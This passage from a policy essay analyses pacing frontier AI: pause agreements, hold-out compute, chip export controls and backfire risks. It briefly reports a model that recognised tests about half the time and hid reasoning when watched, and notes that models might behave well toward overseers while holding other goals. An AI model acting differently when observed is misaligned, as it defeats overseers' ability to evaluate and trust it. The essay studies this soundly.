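Gan chose the values and the cost for illustration, so the date is not a forecast. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement would last to month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, neither side would sign. If restarting took two months, the date would move up to month 10.9. Rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without drafting, so no agreement would start at the baseline cost.

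The 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time is also low. It is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Raising the chance to 90 per cent would take six times as much inspection, which neither country in the example would pay for.

In the simulation, the leader still finishes takeoff first, in month 39.6, even if it pauses for the full 36 months while the follower cheats. Yet the example also treats the leader as defeated once the follower passes the frozen frontier. The shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military confrontation.

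If an agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research and lets inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. The agreement could also require inspectors to work faster each year. Since the window shrinks only because compute grows, an agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop it from shrinking.

### A hold-out with little compute

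Even an agreement between the two leading countries might miss a third country or a secret project. Carlsmith estimates how long such a hold-out would need to match a paused leader if better algorithms let it do more with the same chips:

years to parity = ln(1 ÷ share of the leader's compute) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

Carlsmith used a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. A hold-out with 10 per cent of the leader's compute has to make up a factor of ten, which takes 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A hold-out with 1 per cent needs about four and a half years.

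*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale to compare models that had never been run on the same tests. It estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The first two columns below show how the higher estimate affects Carlsmith's sum.

| Hold-out's compute | Halving every 8 months | Sixfold a year | Sixfold for the industry, but the hold-out works alone |
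|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of the leader's | 27 months | 15 months | About 4 years |
| 1 per cent | 53 months | 31 months | About 26 years |

The sixfold rate comes from an industry with enormous compute for experiments, and Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause because many of those experiments would stop. The last column shows how much this could delay a hold-out, assuming that it has to find every improvement itself and that, as in Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. A hold-out with 1 per cent of the compute would then work at a tenth of the speed. Leaks, published methods or automated research would bring its date forward, towards the one in the previous column.

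Whether a hold-out country overtakes therefore depends more on where its ideas come from than on the exact rate. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute. Controlling algorithms as well would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

The same gains give inspectors more to monitor, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If the number of chips needed to train a given model fell sixfold a year, an agreement that initially covered clusters of 36,000 chips would have to cover clusters of 1,000 two years later to catch the same models.

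### What chip export controls show

The United States already has a policy meant to slow another country's AI development. Since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and other US rules restrict exports of the best AI chips and the fast memory they need. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of this year's AI chips. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

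The controls have held back China's production of AI chips far more than its access to computing power. The Institute for Progress calculated in August that the United States and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American companies could use only about ten times as much as Chinese companies. The difference is mostly due to Chinese companies getting computing power from abroad. US officials have approved some sales, smugglers have moved other chips, and foreign factories may have made chips for Chinese front companies. The largest source is renting, because the rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to a Chinese company but don't stop the company from using them in a data centre abroad. The White House says Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand.

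80,000 Hours describes how far Chinese companies will go to train AI models despite export limits. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, 15 to a case, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. This year, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.

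Researchers need a baseline to separate what the controls prevented from what they diverted, and they have used different ones. Comparing production with access shows how much got past the controls. If each doubling takes 3.25 months, a 50-fold to 100-fold advantage would equal a lead of 18 to 22 months and a tenfold advantage a lead of about 11, so the leaks may have shortened the United States' lead by seven to 11 months.

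AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. Without the controls, the same money would have bought 1.6 times as much compute, which is worth only about two months of progress. Most of the American advantage would then come from higher spending. But Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips freely, and the calculation leaves that out.

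Changes in enforcement give better evidence than either estimate, because they happen on known dates. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require permits for exporting AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The drop is strong evidence that one route had narrowed, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies lost 80 per cent of the compute, since they could rent the same machines in those countries or import through another one.

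The recent tightening of rental rules offers a similar test. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Asian data centres now have spare capacity and that Zhipu AI has postponed model releases for lack of advanced chips. If renters had just moved to other data centres, there would be shortages elsewhere. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which may slow the company now and make later controls less effective.

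The gap between American and Chinese models is a poor measure of what the chip controls achieved, because distillation has also been narrowing it. An evaluator has to count chips, including rented ones, and estimate the effect of copying separately. The Institute for Progress thinks tighter controls on both chips and copying could extend the American lead to more than two years in the best case. Anthropic, which would benefit from such controls, gives a range of 12 to 24 months.

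Chip controls could also determine whether an American pacing measure sends more chips to Chinese companies. American buyers can't get enough chips, so they currently take any that don't go to China. If a pacing rule reduced American demand, suppliers would have chips to spare, and Chinese companies would readily buy or rent them wherever the rules allowed it.

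## How a measure can strengthen the wrong developers or provoke a reaction

Besides possibly helping Chinese companies, a measure that slows American AI development can change which American companies prosper, who has the power to stop AI development, and how voters and officials feel about the technology. Any of these changes could make the measure backfire, even if it delays the regulated companies for as long as intended.

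### When caution costs customers and staff

According to Rodriguez (2026), a company that slows down alone is under pressure because its rivals can use the time to release better models and win customers, investors and the best researchers. If that company is more careful than its rivals, more frontier work goes to people who take bigger risks. A weakly enforced rule could have the same effect because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey it.

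This selection effect outweighs the benefit of caution mainly when rivals are much more reckless. Suppose a careful company and a careless one each do half of all frontier work. If the careful company did all of it, the risk of disaster would be 2 per cent a year, and if the careless one did, 6 per cent. Split evenly, the risk is about 4 per cent. The careful company then adopts a limit that halves its own rate to 1 per cent, which lowers the total to 3.5. If the limit also moves a tenth of all frontier work to the careless company, the total returns to 4 per cent, and any larger shift makes the risk higher than it was before the limit. But if the rival were as careful as the company had been before the limit, the company could lose all its work without raising the total risk above its original level.

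Carelessness can also spread through the companies' own rules. In 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A clause like that lets the least careful company influence everyone's standards. Rodriguez expects the pressure to grow as AI takes over research. If a company paused for a month, a rival whose models did all the research could make several months of progress in that time.

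Amodei thinks caution also attracts recruits. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, an issue of the thezvi newsletter, Zvi objects that Anthropic's success also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Candidates may also exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them to seem a good fit.

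Sacks, who distrusts Amodei's motives, makes a similar claim about customers. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes a post in which he says that the market already punishes unpredictable models, so trading some power for reliability is "simply good business". Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. However, the top 1 per cent of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from business customers, so a few large buyers could determine how much revenue a developer loses by being cautious.

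An evaluator can learn a good deal about selection before any government acts. Anthropic has delayed its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models, so its records over the coming months will show how many customers leave and how many job candidates choose a rival. The company could also count the customers who did not return after it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks this summer. Influence over regulators and investors shifts more slowly, and an evaluator might see that shift only well into a long measure.

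### Whether rivals reciprocate

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position in the usual way, as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so each would exploit the other's restraint, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best by waiting if the other waits and by racing if the other races.

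In Carlsmith's example, country A thinks that if it builds superintelligence before country B, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise A shapes the future. If B builds it first, A puts the risk at 60 per cent, and otherwise B shapes the future. If neither rushes, A puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects a future somewhere between what the two countries would want.

The type of game depends on how A values the outcomes. Suppose A assigns a value of 1 to a future it shapes and 0 to extinction. If neither country rushes and humanity survives, A values the outcome halfway between a future shaped by A and one shaped by B. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the expected value to A.

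| What the countries do | If a future shaped by B is worth 0.5 | If a future shaped by B is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| A rushes alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B rushes alone | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |

If A thinks a future shaped by B would be half as good as one shaped by A, it should wait if B waits and rush if B rushes, which is a stag hunt. If A thinks a future shaped by B would be worth nothing, it gains by rushing in both cases, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes at one ninth, and above that value A has no reason to exploit B's restraint.

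In the stag hunt above, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 46 per cent likely to wait too. Inspections can raise that probability. Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its rival will defect can help cause the race it expects.

The result also depends on A's leaders believing in the danger. If they put the risk of rushing alone below 32.5 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, they would rush even if B waited. Leaders who think the risk is negligible wouldn't want even a mutual slowdown. If instead each country could cause extinction independently, humanity would survive only 20 per cent of the time when both rushed. A's expected value from joining the race would fall to 0.15, less than the 0.2 it would get by letting B rush alone, so A should wait whatever B did.

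There is little evidence on how real rivals respond. Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and 17 days later the White House accord committed six companies to outside audits or evaluations. That looks like reciprocity, but the companies also had the Hugging Face break-in to worry about, and the commitment is a much smaller burden than a delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's delay with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Google released the last of them on 18 November, 12 days before Amodei's essay, so none of the releases was a reaction to the essay.

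Relations with China are also mixed. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president refused to cooperate despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, while Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

A company or government can test whether its rivals will reciprocate by taking a small, reversible step and inviting them to match it. If a rival refuses, the first side learns this before it takes a larger step. But a rival that agrees may still cheat later, when it has more to gain, and the first side might not find out until it has lost its lead.

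### Rules that protect large companies

Critics often suspect that companies asking for slower AI development want protection from competitors. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In August 2026 he called a proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

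The companies have something to gain from a slowdown. Mikhailov points out that training new models costs billions of dollars, so selling existing ones for longer would improve profits as the companies prepare to go public. A slowdown could also lead to rules that hurt the cheaper open-weight and Chinese models. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to regulate.

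Regulation protects large companies when its cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it, and a company with $200 million spends a quarter. Amodei would apply regulation only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That spares most small companies, but a new competitor would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that companies with armies of lawyers get to write such rules and shut others out.

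If every company may use only 5 per cent of its compute for capability research, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival can still do ten times as much research. A cap on the absolute amount of compute used for this research would narrow the gap between them.

The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) accepts that people will naturally suspect a cosy cartel, but argues that governments rightly regulate banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy. This is a good answer to the claim that self-interest discredits the idea of slowing AI development. A measure that protects incumbents would backfire only if it also brought dangerous AI sooner or shifted development to less careful companies. Having fewer developers might make them easier to inspect.

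Sacks wants companies to slow down on their own, and he would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. That avoids capture but exposes careful companies to the selection problem. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe chose stricter product liability in 2025 and that its rules start on 9 December. Liability can also be combined with regulation. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they had followed every rule.

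Before a rule takes effect, an evaluator can estimate its cost for companies of different sizes and compare the companies' lobbying with the final text. Share prices are hard to interpret as a sign of who investors expect to benefit. On the day Amodei published the November essay, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, and investors pointed to a remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Regulatory capture becomes visible only later, in how a regulator treats the companies it oversees.

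### Who can say stop

Of the ways restraint could do harm, Carlsmith worries most that it could concentrate power. A domestic licensing agency concerns Carlsmith less, because it can decide whether development continues without controlling any AI itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but leaves building them to competing companies. The danger is greater if governments merge AI development into one project, or if one country uses overwhelming military power to stop all the others.

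International agreements push AI development towards a single project because somebody has to check a developer's evidence that a risky step is safe before the developer takes it, and that evidence may contain its most valuable secrets. Within one country, a neutral agency can check the evidence. If an international agency did it, the United States would expect Chinese members of its staff to pass the secrets home, where a hidden project could use them. Governments could avoid the problem by pooling their secrets, which centralises development, or by never approving a new model.

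In the 2023 debate about a pause, Quintin Pope argued that AI already concentrates power because it lets people turn money and authority into intelligence more efficiently. He opposed regulation that would leave AI with a few supposedly safer companies, and favoured rules that helped small developers catch up. Astral Codex Ten thought a treaty was unlikely to lead to a world dictatorship, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. Carlsmith adds that restraint might even help by giving societies time to strengthen their checks on power.

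Michigan Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed campaigned for a single agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause or a shutdown, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). David Sacks predicts that such an agency would refuse to approve models until they suppressed opinions that officials disliked. A bipartisan bill under negotiation would also let the government block unsafe models, but companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

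The US government already has a lot of power over AI developers. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. It couldn't check users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. A pacing law with stated grounds, a right of appeal and an end date might leave the government with less arbitrary power than it has now, if the law also limited these older powers.

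*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of companies and national governments. That answers Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself, but a government or company would still have to carry out the assembly's decision.

Lawyers can check most of these safeguards in a draft, including who may order a stop, on what grounds, for how long, and whether the same body also controls any models. But they can't predict how a later government will use the powers, and abuse may go unnoticed if officials can keep their reasons secret.

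### Safety researchers without strong models

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a pause would damage the safety research it was meant to help. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the essay and the debate that followed, Belrose reasoned that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends that still confused it. Belrose also expected governments to require approval for safety research in case it made models more capable, which would slow that research just as drug regulation slows medicine.

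Other participants disputed parts of this. Daniel Filan replied that the early theorists had got some things right and had described something like the direction safety research later took. Belrose also took language models' good behaviour as a sign that safety work was succeeding. Critics answered that a model could behave well towards people with power over it while having other goals, and the two sides didn't settle the point.

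Amodei now partly agrees with Belrose about a pause in 2023, comparing it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If this is right, a pause today would leave researchers plenty to study, provided they could still use the models. Belrose's argument would then apply mainly to rules that keep new models away from safety researchers, such as a nine-month lag without exemptions. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids this problem because it covers only capability research.

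Researchers still can't find every problem by studying older models. OpenAI's Astra recognised tests about half the time, according to Rodriguez, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Researchers who studied only models that never noticed a test might not have known to look for this behaviour.

A government can check part of the risk in advance by asking researchers which projects need the newest model and by timing its approval process on real applications. A trial of the approval process should include harmless projects, because the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research held up work on seasonal flu. No one can count the discoveries that are lost when researchers don't get a model.

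### Backlash and blunt bans

Backlash can come from people angry about AI or from people angry about a measure to restrain it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Institute for Progress), worry that the first kind, a public reaction to disruption, will produce badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. They give this as one reason to prepare narrower measures now.

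Public anger about data centres and fear of uncontrolled AI were separate until recently. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how they merged after the Hugging Face break-in. People who had distrusted AI safety researchers as part of Silicon Valley began to share the researchers' worries. This gives pacing more support, though many of the new supporters may care more about electricity bills than about automated research.

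Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed freezing the construction of AI data centres. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that the bill would cover many ordinary data centres, since it includes sites above 20 megawatts that supply at least 20 kilowatts to each rack of computers. AI accounted for only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* adds that existing data centres would keep running and companies would invest more in using them better, so even a year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only months. Well-funded opponents would probably get the law repealed. A repeal could also discredit better-designed measures, and Carlsmith worries that badly run restraint could polarise people without making anyone safer.

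Opposition comes from more than one party. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quotes two Democratic senators on the proposal. John Fetterman called it "China First", and Mark Warner called it "idiocy".

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for a national freeze because a new data centre can raise electricity bills across a whole region, and local bans may just move it elsewhere. After opposition in Memphis, one developer moved its project across the state line. This is a sound argument for a federal rule to protect residents, but it doesn't show that a freeze would make frontier AI safer. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* attributes some of the resistance to data centres to secrecy about the projects and declining trust in technology companies, so openness might reduce the pressure for a blunt ban.

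Opinion polls give some warning of either kind of backlash. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. That doesn't show whether they would accept higher prices or slower medical research, so a useful survey would describe a specific measure and its drawbacks. Draft bills and local votes show which blunt alternatives are ready if a careful measure fails. It becomes clear whether support will last only after people start to feel the drawbacks.

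### Alarm that speeds up the race

Persuading a government that AI is dangerous could also lead it to speed up development, because warnings about the power of AI support two different beliefs. An official who believes that nobody can control superintelligence has a reason to stop everyone, including their own country, but one who believes that it will decide which country dominates the world has an obvious reason to build it first.

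Some people who take the danger seriously have recommended a race. Carlsmith cites a 2024 proposal by Amodei for democracies to scale up quickly, block their rivals' access to chips and then offer to share the benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Both plans rely on speed to get an agreement on good terms, but a rival that expects to lose has a reason to accelerate before the offer comes.

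Trump's response to the calls for pacing fits the fear that such calls could provoke acceleration, though it is weak evidence that they did. On the day of the White House accord, he told his audience that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He also ordered the government to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". But his administration was already promoting faster development, and the accord included new safeguards.

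Qian thinks fear of China prevents restraint however large the measured American lead is. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, but this hasn't reassured people in Washington, so "get ahead first" can serve as a permanent objection to slowing down. If Qian is right, better measurements of the lead won't be enough to make a pacing measure acceptable.

To look for early signs of this reaction, an evaluator could survey officials, describing the same evidence to some as a loss of control and to others as a contest with China, and compare the policies they choose. Budgets would show whether a government was paying for a national AI project while it discussed limits. A secret programme would leave much less evidence, and other countries might learn of the programme only when its models appeared.

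## Models, forecasts and exercises before any trial

A government can look for many side effects without slowing anyone down. It can map the ways a measure might do harm, simulate the measure, collect forecasts, rehearse it with officials and companies, or pay people to find weaknesses in the draft. These methods cost little, and mistakes made in using them hurt nobody. But they all depend on assumptions about how companies will behave under a rule that has never existed.

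### Mapping harms in advance

People who evaluate health programmes often begin with a logic model, a diagram of the steps by which the programme should work. In *'Dark logic'*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) proposed a second diagram showing how the same programme could do harm. Bonell had led the evaluation of a youth-work programme that was meant to reduce teenage pregnancy but seemed to increase it. One conceivable reason is that such programmes introduce teenagers at risk to one another. An evaluator who had thought of this beforehand could have asked about friendships from the start.

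To draw a dark logic model, evaluators start with theory about how people respond to the institutions around them. They compare similar programmes, including ones where the expected harm never appeared, and ask the people involved how the plan could go wrong. The paper applied this process to the youth-work programme only afterwards, so it is weak evidence that such a model would have revealed the problem in time.

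Catlow, Bhardwaj-Gosling and colleagues (2021) used the method before a trial that would send doctors automated reports on their colonoscopies. For *Using a dark logic model to explore adverse effects*, they interviewed doctors at six English hospital centres to learn how doctors might game the figures. A regulator planning to tie limits to capability scores could interview AI researchers in the same way. The people who produce a score know best how to distort it, and they may speak more freely before anything depends on the score.

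The psychologist Gary Klein's pre-mortem is a quicker way to collect possible harms. The organiser asks a group to imagine that the plan has failed badly, and each person writes down possible reasons alone before the group compares lists. This lets people who doubt the plan say so without seeming disloyal. For a pacing measure, the organiser might ask staff from several companies to imagine that it is December 2028, the nine-month lag on research models is in force, and AI has become more dangerous than it would have been without the rule. Their explanations could go into a harm map like this one.

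| What the lag changes | What might happen next | Possible harm | When this is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's staff can't use its newest model for AI research | Rivals outside the rule buy access and use the model for theirs | Rivals have a better research assistant than the company that built it | Models improve a great deal in nine months |
| Each new model waits nine months before doing research | A thief copies its weights during the wait | The thief can use the model for research before its owner | Security is weak |
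| Researchers work less with new models | The company trains stronger models anyway | A fault passes through several generations before anyone notices it | The rule has no exemption for safety research |
| Older models do the research | They help to shape their successors | Worse-behaved models have more influence over better ones | Newer models are better aligned |
| The end of training starts the clock | The company declares training finished early and calls later changes minor | The rule causes less delay than promised | The rule defines training loosely |

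A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposal raised two of these problems: capabilities could build up without real-world feedback on alignment, and it would be hard to decide when training ends. Public use would supply some of that feedback, since customers would probably get each model before its developer could use it for research. But some of those customers are rivals, so early access also creates the problem in the table's first row.

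A harm map can cover displacement, rebound, substitution and backfire. It shows an evaluator what to measure, but not how likely or large each harm would be. Anyone can also write a long list of harms for a rule they dislike, so the organisers should map the harms of doing nothing just as thoroughly.

### Simulating a rule

To estimate the size of an effect, researchers can run a computer model with and without the rule and compare the dates. The AI Futures Project does this with its AI Futures Model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the calculation has three stages:

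- Until the Automated Coder milestone, the model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the length of task that its users think full automation of coding requires. It adjusts the trend for changes in the growth of compute and for the help AI gives to researchers.
- After that milestone, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The default settings give a researcher in the top 0.1 per cent 3.7 times the taste of a median one.
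- Finally, AI does all the research. If its taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise the acceleration fizzles out until more compute arrives.

Compute rules enter the calculation mainly through the speed of experiments, X, which depends on the compute available for them, C, and on coding labour from people and AI, L:

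X = [α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

Here α is the weight on compute. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns, so ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much, and ten times the labour as about 3.2 times as much. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight in the formula, and both are measured relative to their levels before a rule takes effect. If the rule cuts a company's compute for experiments to a tenth, experiments run at 45 per cent of their old speed. If AI then supplies ten times as much coding labour, the speed recovers to 74 per cent. The formula therefore accounts for one kind of substitution, labour for compute.

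The AI Futures Project used this model to compare two of its own proposals, minimum compute shares and the nine-month lag. From this comparison, it expects the shares to slow progress more than the lag at low capability levels, and less at high ones. It assumed that the shares begin at the Automated Coder milestone.

The two-month delay projected for Amodei's shorter waiting period is the median of a wide range. Lifland calls the assumptions behind it generous, because they assume the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version would cover only much more capable models, so it would probably delay progress less.

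The delay also grows more slowly than the wait that causes it. In Gould and Bostock's runs, a 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait but causes 3.4 times the delay. Scaling up the result for a short wait in proportion would therefore probably exaggerate the effect of a nine-month lag.

### How far to trust the numbers

Only some of the model's parameters are based on data. The others, including the weight on compute in the example above, are intuitive guesses, which anyone can change on the model's website. With a weight of 0.2, cutting compute to a tenth leaves experiments at 72 per cent of their old speed, and with a weight of 0.8 it leaves them at 29 per cent. The same rule could therefore be a mild inconvenience or a severe restriction.

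The model's forecast dates had already changed considerably before this autumn's revisions. The version published in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version, mostly because the group had improved its modelling of AI's contribution to research. Three months later, Kokotajlo (2026) reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

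The model is still useful for comparing rules despite these revisions. If the Automated Coder arrives a year later than expected, it does so in runs both with and without the rule, so much of the error cancels out. Errors about how research responds to compute, or to a better AI assistant, don't cancel, because the rule changes those things. A regulator should therefore worry most about the parameters the rule acts on.

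The assumed length of takeoff can affect some of a model's results much more than others. When Gan doubled the full-speed takeoff in one model from 18 to 36 months, the date by which a mutual pause becomes too hard to police barely moved, from month 18.9 to month 19.1. But the best time to start a one-sided pause moved from the first day to month 14.8. A government that saw only the 18-month results would have no reason to suspect that the best time to start a one-sided pause depends so heavily on the length of takeoff.

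The modellers also correct their results by hand. Lifland moved his median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He also raised from 43 to 60 per cent the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy, and a shift towards research that needs less compute. Such corrections are sensible, but a regulator should see the figures before and after them.

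A second model with different assumptions helps show which results are fragile. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, only compute limits algorithmic progress, so a limit on compute would probably cause a longer delay than in the first model. If a measure looks worthwhile only in the first model, the case for it depends on a disputed assumption.

Both models describe developers and leave out what their customers do. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how people choose between AI services that society can monitor and ones it can't when a policy changes the relative costs. It aims to find when raising the cost of access steers people as intended, when it has little effect, and when it makes uncontrolled spread worse. A pacing measure could raise such costs unintentionally. If a limit on American models led businesses to run open-weight models on their own machines,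 the AI Futures Model could project a satisfactory delay while the government became less able to monitor how people were using AI.

### When the rule changes the pattern

A model fitted to past behaviour can fail when a policy gives people a reason to behave differently. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. In the 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it looked as if a government could create jobs by allowing higher inflation. But the pattern depended on people not expecting the inflation. Once workers and employers expected it, they built it into wages, and the extra jobs disappeared.

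A model fitted to past AI research may not predict how companies would respond to a limit on compute. Companies chose their current methods while compute was growing several-fold a year, so they had little reason to economise on it. The model will show research depending on compute, but part of that dependence came from the companies' choices. If a rule made compute scarce, they would look for experiments that use less of it, and the fitted relationship would change just as the regulator began to rely on the model.

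A simulation of the nine-month lag could overstate its effect if it ignores how companies would change their schedules. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, so that without the rule its newest model is on average three months old. Under the lag, the newest model it may use for research is between nine and 15 months old, or 12 on average. A simulation that kept the old schedule would therefore predict that the rule makes research assistants nine months older. But the rule gives the company a reason to finish a slightly better model every month. The newest one it may use would then be about 9.5 months old on average, or 6.5 months older than without the rule. The company would have recovered more than a quarter of the lag without breaking the rule.

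Modellers can reduce the problem by building on facts that a rule doesn't change, such as how much compute an experiment needs, and letting the simulated company choose its own response. They then have to guess the company's goals and options. A company close to running out of money may behave very differently from one with a secure lead. A simulated company also can't use a loophole that nobody programmed.

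### Forecasts that depend on the rule

Forecasters can use knowledge that no simulation contains. An organiser might ask them how likely AI research is to be fully automated within two years if a pacing law passes, and how likely if it does not. The difference between the two probabilities may not be due to the law alone, because the events that lead a government to pass it may also change how fast AI develops.

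Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which would make both the law and early automation more likely.

| | Chance that the law passes | Automation within two years, no law | Automation within two years, with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| No jump | 10% | 30% | 20% |

The law lowers the chance of automation by 10 percentage points whether or not there has been a jump. But if the law passes, there is a two-thirds chance that there has been one. The correct forecasts of automation are therefore 47 per cent if the law passes and 32 per cent if it does not. A minister who compared them would wrongly conclude that the law raises the chance of automation by 15 points.

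The example is realistic in that American laws of this kind often follow a disaster. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal estimated that an ordinary pacing law would take four to six years to come into force, but pointed out that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened company accounting, about eight months after Enron collapsed. If a pacing law passes quickly, something alarming has probably happened first.

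The organiser can avoid this trap by asking for separate forecasts with and without a jump, as in the table, but this works only for causes somebody has thought of. The organiser could also ask what would happen if the government decided whether to pass the law by drawing lots, so that earlier events had no influence on the decision. Few people find that question natural, so the organiser would have to check that the forecasters had understood it.

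Expert elicitation is a more structured way of asking. Each expert gives a range alone, explains it, reads the others' reasons and then revises it. The answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also changed depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. These differences are too large for such answers to be used to estimate a delay of a few months.

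Experts give better answers to smaller questions because they can connect them to things they have seen. A research manager could estimate what share of the team would leave if its compute fell by four fifths, or how long it would take to move a project to a university, rather than the total delay a measure would cause. An evaluator can combine the answers in a simulation and later check each one separately.

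Experts can still all be wrong in the same direction. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. METR then found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The error may be smaller than it looks, since METR's interval starts at 1.3, where Greenblatt's ends. But these experts were unusually well placed to judge, and they underestimated a change that was already under way. The response to a new rule should be harder to forecast.

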